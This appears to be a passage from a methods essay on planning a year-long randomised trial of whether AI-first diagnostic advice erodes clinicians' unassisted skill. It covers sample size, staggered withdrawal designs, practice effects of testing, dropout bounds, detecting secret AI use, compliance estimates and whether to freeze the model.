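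A slower loss requires a much larger sample, because n is inversely proportional to the square of δ. In the running example, AI-first clinicians end the year 4 points behind the no-AI arm, which is a third of a point a month. At that rate, every figure in the last column would be nine times as large, and a 12-month trial would require 234 clinicians per arm, compared with the 80 in the hypothetical trial.

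That may be too pessimistic, since a σ_b of 1 is probably too high for a whole year. It would mean that about a third of clinicians gained or lost at least 12 points relative to their arm's average. A σ_b of 0.4 roughly fits the correlation of 0.6 between tests in the earlier calculations. With that value and tests every three months, the trial would need 97 clinicians per arm. With the 80 it has, it would have about a 72% chance of detecting the loss. Researchers can estimate σ_b in a pilot study, but only if the pilot lasts long enough to show how clinicians' slopes differ.

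Slopes may also vary more in one arm than in the other. Some AI-first clinicians might study the AI's reasons and improve, while others copy its answers and decline. *Power formulas for mixed effects models with random slope and intercept* (Zhao and Edland, 2021) extends the formula to unequal variation, unequal arm sizes and dropout. If σ_b were 2 in the AI-first arm and 1 in the no-AI arm, the six-month trial above would require 81 clinicians per arm instead of 57.

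### Sudden losses and reduced effort

This reasoning applies only if the loss is gradual. If AI-first clinicians instead lost 4 points in their first week and nothing afterwards, a trial that tested everyone at the start and again after two weeks could detect the loss with 93 clinicians per arm. With a σ_b of 1, the same comparison at month twelve would require 234 per arm, because clinicians' scores would have drifted apart for other reasons in the meantime.

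If clinicians lost the same 4 points evenly over the year, they would lose only a sixth of a point during the two-week trial, and detecting that would require more than 50,000 clinicians per arm. A short trial that finds no loss is therefore good evidence against a large, sudden loss but almost no evidence against a slow one.

Reduced effort is a likely cause of a sudden drop, like those in the experiments with fractions and reading questions. A trial lasting a few weeks could test this by paying a random half of each arm for right answers on the final test. If payment closed the gap between the arms, the clinicians would still have the skill.

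Immediate and gradual loss may occur together. Tatel's line for accuracy starts with a drop of a quarter of a standard deviation at the shortest intervals, followed by a monthly decline. At that rate, the clinicians would lose 3 points almost at once and then about 1 point a month. By contrast, the estimated harm to the Chinese pupils who used AI for homework built up gradually.

Fitting a straight line to a sudden loss gives a misleading forecast. If the gap between the arms is 0 at the start, −4 at month three and −4 at month six, the fitted slope is −0.67 points a month, which projects another 4-point loss by month twelve. *Power and sample-size calculations for trials that compare slopes over time*, which describes software for planning such trials, also assumes that the outcome changes linearly. That assumption is reasonable for choosing a sample size, but researchers should look at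 the gap at each test before they describe the loss as gradual. An unassisted test in the second or third week would be especially useful, since the hypothetical trial has none before month three.

### Staggered starts and withdrawals

Parallel arms show how far apart clinicians are after a year of AI use. To find out how the effect depends on the length of use, researchers can make different people start and stop at different times. A stepped wedge trial, a design many hospitals already know, introduces a treatment to one group after another. Wang and Baiocchi add groups that begin with the AI and lose it at staggered times, which makes the wedge "double". With four quarters there are eight groups:

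| Group | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Stop in quarter 4 | AI | AI | AI | – |
| Stop in quarter 3 | AI | AI | – | – |
| Stop in quarter 2 | AI | – | – | – |
| Start in quarter 2 | – | AI | AI | AI |
| Start in quarter 3 | – | – | AI | AI |
| Start in quarter 4 | – | – | – | AI |
| Never | – | – | – | – |

Each effect is a difference between the average scores of groups in the same column. In quarter 3, for example:

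| Effect | Groups to compare |
|---|---|
| Global | "Always" and "stop in quarter 4", against "never" and "start in quarter 4" |
| Immediate | "Start in quarter 3", against "never" and "start in quarter 4" |
| Habituation | "Always" and "stop in quarter 4", against "start in quarter 3" |
| Skilling | "Stop in quarter 3", against "never" and "start in quarter 4" |

People who will stop using AI in quarter 4 can count as "always" users until then, because they have had it throughout. Likewise, people who will start in quarter 4 can count as non-users until then.

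Measuring the skilling effect after three, six and nine months of AI use helps show how skill changes over the long run. Gaps of −1, −2 and −3 points would suggest a gradual loss, while a gap of −3 points at all three times would suggest a sudden one. Researchers can also keep testing people who have stopped using AI to see whether their skill recovers.

Wang and Baiocchi's grid has one decision per column, so the skilling effect concerns the first decision after the AI is removed. A quarter contains about 130 cases, and a clinician who works through them without the AI may regain lost skill. The comparison should therefore use a test at the beginning of the quarter.

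The design needs many participants. Wang and Baiocchi derive group sizes that minimise the worst-case total error across the four effects. For 240 clinicians and four quarters, their formula assigns about 43 to the "never" group, 36 to "always", 94 to the three groups that start late and 67 to the three that stop early. Only the "always" and "never" groups, a third of the clinicians, still contribute to the global effect in quarter 4. The estimate of the skilling effect in that quarter compares about 25 people with 43, and its standard error is 3.0 points, compared with 1.9 for two parallel arms of 80. Matching the precision of the parallel arms would take about 600 clinicians.

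The assumptions about separate clinicians, no anticipation and a fixed AI also become harder to satisfy. Colleagues in the same department will gain and lose access to the AI throughout the year, and researchers must keep each clinician's dates secret so that she cannot prepare. Wang and Baiocchi suggest storing a schedule for each clinician in the hospital's software, which could switch the AI on and off automatically. They also assume that the AI affects patients only through the clinician's decision, which is true by design in a trial that scores diagnoses of written cases.

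### Adapting the design to two advice orders

Two protocols could share a "never" group, but each would need its own "always" group and its own groups that start or stop partway through. A trial lasting four quarters would need 15 groups, with 16 clinicians in each. The estimated skilling effect of one protocol in the last quarter would have a standard error of 4.2 points, as large as the loss in the running example.

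The staggered starts are the obvious part to drop because they separate the immediate effect from habituation, which matters for accuracy with the AI but not for unassisted skill. The hypothetical trial would keep its three arms of 80, but a random third of the clinicians in each AI arm would lose the AI and take their unassisted test at month four, another third at month eight and the rest at month twelve. Researchers would test a third of the no-AI arm on each date for comparison.

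Spreading the tests out this way reduces precision. If the loss is linear, the estimate of a year's loss would have a standard error of about 2.1 points after adjusting for baseline, compared with 1.5 if everyone took the test at month twelve. The researchers would learn something about when the loss occurs, but would need almost twice as many clinicians to measure its total size equally well.

### When the tests prevent the loss

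Repeated tests without AI also give people practice without AI, which can reduce the skill loss the tests are meant to measure. *The effect of testing and feedback on the forgetting curves* (2019) reports a randomised trial in which 106 medical trainees learned to read elbow X-rays by working through 80 of them. Some then had no test for 12 months, while the others took a 20-case test every two months. By month twelve, the trainees without tests had lost 8.1% relative to the others, who showed no significant loss. Adding feedback to some of the tests made no detectable difference.

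Five tests before the last one would have given the tested trainees about 100 extra X-rays, more than the original training, so it is not surprising that they kept the skill. Recalling some information can also improve people's memory of related information, according to *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, a review of research on testing and memory. Giving clinicians new cases each time therefore does not solve the problem.

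In the hypothetical trial, quarterly tests of 40 cases would give every clinician 120 unassisted cases between the baseline and the test at month twelve. This adds little practice for clinicians in the no-AI arm, who already diagnose 520 cases alone during the year. Clinicians in the AI-first arm see a recommendation first in all their other trial cases, so the tests would help them most and shrink their gap with the no-AI arm.

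Quarterly tests would probably also shrink the difference between the two advice orders. Human-first clinicians already write their own answer to ten cases a week and then receive feedback, which is much like taking a small test. If the human-first protocol preserves skill, this practice may well be the reason. Quarterly tests would give AI-first clinicians some of the same practice. If that prevented half of a four-point loss, the trial would need four times as many clinicians to detect the remaining two points.

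Testing each clinician only once after the baseline avoids this. Staggered withdrawal avoids it if the AI arms take no unassisted tests before they lose the AI. *The acquisition and retention of ECG interpretation skills*, a study of reading heart traces, used the same principle and randomly assigned each participant to one later test, 2 to 4, 10 to 12 or 18 to 20 weeks after a web-based lesson. Tatel also recommends separate samples for different intervals, and warns that people can relearn a skill quickly during the test. Researchers could check for this by comparing performance on the first ten and last ten cases of a 40-case test, if the cases come in random order.

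Another solution is to randomise the testing. Half of each arm could take the quarterly tests, and the other half none between the baseline and month twelve. The trial would then measure the effect of a year of AI both on people who never practise without it and on people who get regular practice from the tests. With 40 clinicians per arm in each half, the difference between two arms would have a standard error of about 2.1 points after adjusting for baseline.

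The best of these options depends on what the hospital might do with the answer. If it would consider regular unassisted sessions for its staff, randomising the tests is worth the loss of precision, because 20 cases every two months would be a small amount of work to protect a skill. If it only wants to know whether a year of AI-first leaves clinicians worse off than a year of human-first, the hypothetical trial should replace its quarterly tests with one for everyone at the start and another at month twelve.

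## Dropout, outside AI use and changing models

A year-long trial allows time for a gradual loss of skill to appear, but also for clinicians to leave, try other AI tools or stop following their protocol, and the AI itself may change. Random assignment makes the arms comparable at the start, but these changes could make them less comparable later.

### Uneven dropout

Suppose AI use has no effect on skill. Each arm starts with 40 strong clinicians, who would score 85% on the final test, and 40 weaker ones, who would score 65%. In the AI-first arm, ten of each leave for unrelated reasons, and the rest average 75%. In the no-AI arm, 20 of the weaker clinicians leave because they find the cases discouraging without help. The remaining 60 average:

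(40 × 85% + 20 × 65%) ÷ 60 ≈ 78%

AI-first now seems to have lowered clinicians' skill by about 3 points, even though both arms lost a quarter of their members. Equal dropout rates are therefore only mildly reassuring. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 64% of the AI arm and 66% of the other arm finished, and the finishers in the two arms had similar backgrounds. Trattner warns that such similarities cannot prove that dropout was harmless. Excluding participants can cause the same problem, and may have done so in the first fraction experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*.

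Researchers can calculate how many people to recruit by dividing the number they need at the end by the share they expect to keep. If they need 80 clinicians per arm at month twelve and expect 80% retention, they should recruit 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100 per arm. Trattner notes that this gives the right number only on average. If each clinician independently has an 80% chance of staying, an arm of 100 has about a 44% chance of ending with fewer than 80. Recruiting about 107 would reduce that risk to below 10%. Recruiting more clinicians restores the precision lost to dropout but does not correct any bias that dropout causes.

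Researchers should try to keep people in the trial. Contractor and Reyes paid students $5 for attending only the first session and $50 for attending both. They also sent reminders and let students choose when to return, and 96.7% came back about a week later. Keeping clinicians for a year will be harder, but those who stop doing the weekly cases can still take the final test. Researchers need their scores for an intention-to-treat analysis, so they should ask these clinicians to take the test and pay them for it.

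### Best-case and worst-case bounds

When scores are missing, researchers can work out the most extreme results that the missing people could have produced. Suppose the hypothetical trial ends like this:

| | AI-first | No AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians assigned | 80 | 80 |
| Clinicians tested at month twelve | 68 | 72 |
| Average among those tested | 71% | 75% |
| Average if all the missing clinicians had scored 0% | 60.4% | 67.5% |
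| Average if all the missing clinicians had scored 100% | 75.4% | 77.5% |

Among those tested, AI-first clinicians are 4 points behind no-AI clinicians. In the worst case for AI-first, its missing clinicians would all have scored 0% and the missing no-AI clinicians 100%, so the difference would be 60.4 − 77.5, or about −17 points. In the best case, those scores are reversed and the difference is 75.4 − 67.5, or about +8 points. These bounds need no assumptions about why people left, but they do not include sampling uncertainty.

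The bounds are also very wide. With an observed gap of 4 points, they exclude zero only if each arm loses fewer than 4% of its clinicians. Researchers can narrow the bounds by ruling out implausible scores. If every missing clinician would have scored between 50% and 90%, the difference lies between about −9 and +1 points.

Another approach is to calculate what scores the missing clinicians would have needed to overturn the result. If the missing no-AI clinicians would have averaged 75% like their colleagues, the missing AI-first clinicians would have needed to average 98% to close the gap, which is implausible. A more plausible threat is that the AI-first arm lost some of its best clinicians and the no-AI arm some of its worst. If the missing AI-first clinicians would have averaged 81% and the missing no-AI clinicians 65%, the gap would shrink to 1.5 points.

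### Imputation and weighting

In imputation, researchers replace each missing score with a prediction based on what they know about the person, such as her baseline score and experience. They usually do this many times with random variation, so that the final confidence interval reflects the uncertainty of the predictions. Weighting uses the people who stayed to represent similar people who left, by giving each person who stayed a weight of 1 divided by her probability of staying.

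In the first example, all the strong no-AI clinicians stayed, so each has a weight of 1. Half of the weaker ones stayed, so each has a weight of 2:

(40 × 85% + 20 × 2 × 65%) ÷ 80 = 75%

The false loss disappears. Both methods assume that scores are missing at random, which means that among people with the same recorded traits, those who left would have had the same average score as those who stayed. Suppose instead that the weaker clinicians who stayed average 70% and those who left would have averaged 60%. The unweighted average is then 80% and the weighted one 77.5%, so weighting removes only half the error.

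A year of weekly cases should improve predictions of unassisted skill, but the predictions will be weakest in the AI-first arm, where researchers most need them. Participants in the no-AI and human-first arms give unassisted answers every week, whereas those in the AI-first arm give none.

### People who refuse to work without AI

Some people leave before a trial begins because they don't want to risk working without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, described how this undermined its trial of software developers. An earlier METR study found that AI made experienced developers take 19% longer to complete tasks. In August 2025 METR began a new experiment with 57 developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects. It randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI.

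More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made people more selective.

Developers from the original study took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the trial was missing the people and tasks for which AI would have saved the most time. It calls the data very weak evidence about the size of the change.

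People who refuse to join a trial or withhold a task do so before assignment, so this does not make the compared groups differ, but it does limit the result to the people and tasks that remain. Abandoning a task after learning that AI is forbidden is more serious, because it leaves different tasks in the two conditions. Some of METR's developers did this, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

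METR is considering giving everyone fixed tasks, which the hypothetical trial already does. It is also considering assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. That would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but would probably deter even more developers from taking part.

The no-AI arm should consist of clinicians who agree to avoid diagnostic AI in their ordinary work as well as in the ten written cases each week, at hospitals where working without it is normal. Clinicians might accept a ban more readily if it covered only the written cases. But a clinician who also diagnosed 100 patients a week with a chatbot would hardly be working without AI, and a year of this could affect her skill as much as the AI-first protocol would. The wider ban will exclude many heavy users, so researchers should report how many clinicians refuse it.

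### Secret use of AI

Some participants agree to work without AI and then use it anyway. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), researchers told online participants not to use outside chatbots, then examined the answers of those who had pasted in text. They judged that much of the pasted text had probably come from a chatbot. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, about 13% of participants assigned to work without AI seem to have used it. The researchers saved a copy of each answer every minute and found direct evidence, such as fragments of a chatbot conversation, for 6% of that group. Another 7% had left the page and then added a suspiciously large block of text.

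The amount of cheating varies widely with where participants are recruited. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on two websites that supply paid participants, and suspected 8% of people on Prolific and 84% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk of using AI. They suspected nobody in a separate Prolific group that had promised not to use AI, but with 50 people per group the difference could have been due to chance. Clinicians recruited through their hospitals may well cheat less than participants from either website, though they would have many more opportunities to use AI over a year than during a five-minute survey.

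Outside AI use during the weekly cases makes the arms more alike, but using it during the final test could bias the result more. Suppose AI-first clinicians would score 71% alone and 82% with AI, and a fifth of them secretly use it. Their arm would average 73.2%, which would hide more than half of a four-point loss. Clinicians in the no-AI arm may cheat less because they have had less practice at asking AI for help. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had been allowed AI broke the rules of the first closed test more often than the others, although the researchers conclude that this explains at most a modest share of their higher scores.

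That happened with two supervisors in each room, so supervision is imperfect, but it is the best protection for a test of skill. Usage logs are weaker because, although they can show copying, pasting and switching to other pages, people leave a page for many reasons. Xu and Malkin found that frequent switching was a poor guide to AI use. They mainly checked for copied questions and long pasted answers, which suits essays better than diagnoses, because a participant can read a short answer such as "pulmonary embolism" on a phone and type it in.

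Some AI agents can also fill in a web page for the user. When Xu and Malkin tried three of them in February 2026, Claude's agent entered text without producing any paste or keyboard events. The missing keystrokes suggested that an agent had been used, but newer agents may not leave the same clue.

Asking participants whether they used AI helps only a little. None of the 150 people on Prolific admitted using it, including those Xu and Malkin suspected of doing so. Software that detects AI writing also makes mistakes, and it flagged 12.8% of the text written by Contractor and Reyes's no-AI students, whose AI use was close to zero. For the hypothetical trial, the best plan is to supervise the baseline and final tests, log the weekly cases, and ask participants about outside AI use while promising to pay them whatever they answer.

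### Token first answers

A clinician assigned to the human-first protocol who types a token first answer and waits for the AI is obeying the rules, but she is working almost as she would under the AI-first protocol.

Response times and first-answer accuracy can reveal this, and the no-AI arm provides the standard for both. Suppose no-AI clinicians take four minutes per case and get 75% right. In the first month, human-first clinicians' first answers look much the same. By month six, many arrive within 30 seconds, and only 62% of all first answers are right. If token answers are right 10% of the time and the other first answers are still 75% accurate, the share of token answers is:

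(75 − 62) ÷ (75 − 10) = 20%

Short answer times together with low accuracy are better evidence of token answers than short times alone, since an expert may recognise an embolism at once. But first answers might also be getting worse because clinicians are losing skill. The supervised test helps to separate these explanations. If human-first clinicians score 62% on the weekly cases but 75% on the supervised test, they can still diagnose and have stopped trying on the weekly cases. Lost skill becomes much more likely if they score 62% on both.

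If a clinician looks up answers before recording her own, her first answers will be unusually accurate. If she has seen the trial's own AI recommendations, her first answers will also match the trial's planted mistakes more often than the no-AI arm's answers do.

Researchers should set these criteria before the trial and apply them to many cases at a time. Over 40 cases, a clinician's accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of almost 7 percentage points, so one bad month is weak evidence of a real decline.

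### The effect among people who comply

Suppose a fifth of the human-first clinicians write token answers on every case and the rest never do. When both arms are tested without AI at month twelve, the whole human-first arm scores 4 points higher than the AI-first arm. This intention-to-treat estimate is the right one for a hospital that expects its own staff to behave similarly.

A hospital might also want to know how much the protocol helps people who follow it. If the clinicians who wrote token answers gained nothing from being in the human-first arm, the other 80% must account for the whole difference:

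4 = 0.8 × effect + 0.2 × 0

effect = 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 points

More generally, the divisor is the share of the human-first arm who actually follow the human-first protocol, minus the share of the AI-first arm who do. If 10% of AI-first clinicians write down a diagnosis before looking at the AI's, the divisor is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and the estimate rises to 5.7 points.

This is the effect among compliers, meaning people who would follow the human-first protocol if assigned to it but not otherwise. Contractor and Reyes used the same method. Permission to use AI raised students' immediate test scores by 6.7 percentage points and raised AI use, measured through accounts the researchers provided, by 67.3 points. Dividing 6.7 by 0.673 gives an effect of 10.0 points. Errors in measuring compliance change this estimate. Students' own reports showed a smaller increase in use, 59.9 points, which would have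 given an effect of about 11.2 points.

The calculation also relies on several assumptions beyond random assignment and complete follow-up:

- Assignment affects skill only by changing whether people follow the protocol. If hasty answers were still worth 1 point to the clinicians who gave them, the effect among compliers would be (4 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8 = 4.75 points.
- Nobody does the opposite of what they are assigned, for example by answering first only when told not to.
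- One clinician's assignment does not affect another's skill.

Dividing by 0.8 does not make the evidence any stronger either, because a standard error of 1.9 points becomes 2.4.

Removing the clinicians who wrote token answers can bias the comparison between arms. Suppose the order has no effect and both arms average 75%. In each arm, 64 conscientious clinicians average 77.5%, and 16 who are inclined to cut corners average 65%. Removing those 16 from the human-first arm raises its average to 77.5% and creates a false advantage of 2.5 points. The researchers cannot remove the 16 similar clinicians from the AI-first arm, because nobody there had to write a first answer that would have identified them. Excluding the six human-first doctors who broke the instructions in Everett and colleagues' trial carries this risk.

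### Freezing the AI or letting it change

Researchers can freeze the AI for the whole trial so that everyone receives the same treatment throughout, as Wang and Baiocchi assume in their definitions of long-run effects. But by the time the results appear, hospitals may be using a much better one. Xu and Malkin report that even for their small survey, every major provider released new models between data collection and the end of the analysis. Clinicians in a year-long trial may also start to ignore a frozen AI once they know a better one exists.

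Allowing AI updates keeps the trial closer to current practice but makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose the AI is wrong on 20% of cases until month six and 5% afterwards. The human-first protocol would be about 2.4 percentage points more accurate before the update and slightly less accurate after it, by the calculation from Yan's trial of student teachers. The average over the year would be about 1 point, which would not match the difference with either version of the AI. If clinicians also followed the AI more often after month six, the researchers could not tell whether the clinicians had become used to it or had noticed the improvement.

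Whichever approach they choose, researchers need a record of what each clinician saw. Trattner recommends archiving model versions, prompts, outputs, error rates and any documents the system retrieved. Recording the date and time of every recommendation would let researchers match it to a model version. If they froze the AI, they could also run each new version on the trial's cases, without showing anyone the output, to see how far the frozen version had fallen behind.

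The date people join matters too. Suppose recruitment takes six months and the AI changes halfway through. If most AI-first clinicians join early and most no-AI clinicians join late, the arms will differ in the months they cover as well as in their protocol. Randomising within calendar periods prevents this by dividing each month's recruits equally among the three arms. The analysis then compares people who joined in the same month.

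Staggered recruitment can also help separate the effects of experience with AI from those of model updates. If half the clinicians start in January and half in July, then in September all will be using the same version, but some will have used AI for eight months and others for two. A difference between the groups is evidence about the effect of length of use, provided that start dates were randomised.

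Freezing the AI, by storing all its recommendations in advance, is the better choice for the hypothetical trial. The result will then apply to an AI with a known error rate, which makes it easier to relate to a future system than a result averaged over several versions.

### Withholding and withdrawing a helpful tool

Clinicians in the no-AI arm go without a tool that might help them, and those in the AI arms eventually lose it. Trattner argues that researchers should not withhold assistance that people would ordinarily be entitled to in real, high-stakes decisions, and should use simulations or past cases instead. The hypothetical trial's written cases meet this standard, but a ban on diagnostic AI in clinicians' ordinary work might not. Such a ban is easier to defend at hospitals that have not yet introduced diagnostic AI than at those that would have to switch it off.

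The AI arms also carry a risk, because any loss of skill from AI-first could harm the clinicians' real patients. Consent forms should mention this, and clinicians should know that some of the AI's recommendations will be wrong. Feedback after each case corrects the planted errors before a clinician can apply them to a patient. Trattner says researchers should not delay a necessary correction just to keep a later test uncontaminated.

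Researchers can offer the AI to the no-AI arm at the end of the trial. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 62% of people who had worked without AI wanted to try it when given the chance. If clinicians in the AI arms have lost skill, they should get unassisted practice with feedback.

A long trial also needs a stopping rule, which an independent committee should apply so that the researchers do not see the results early. Testing more than once raises the chance of a false positive. If tests at months six and twelve have a correlation of 0.6 and each uses the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 9%. A common solution is to stop early only if p is below 0.001.

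That rule would protect clinicians only from large losses. Suppose half of each arm takes an unassisted test at month six, so that the other half doesn't get the extra practice. With a standard error of about 2.1 points, the committee would stop the trial only if the gap between arms reached 7 points. A gradual loss that reached 4 points by the end of the year would be well below that threshold at month six. The committee could choose a less strict threshold for harm and accept more false alarms, which seems reasonable when a missed loss would harm patients.

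A large early gain in accuracy with the AI is a weaker reason to stop the trial. It would show that the tool helps clinicians while they have it, but stopping then would leave its effect on their unaided skill unknown. As long as the trial uses written cases, continuing to month twelve does not deprive any patient of that gain.
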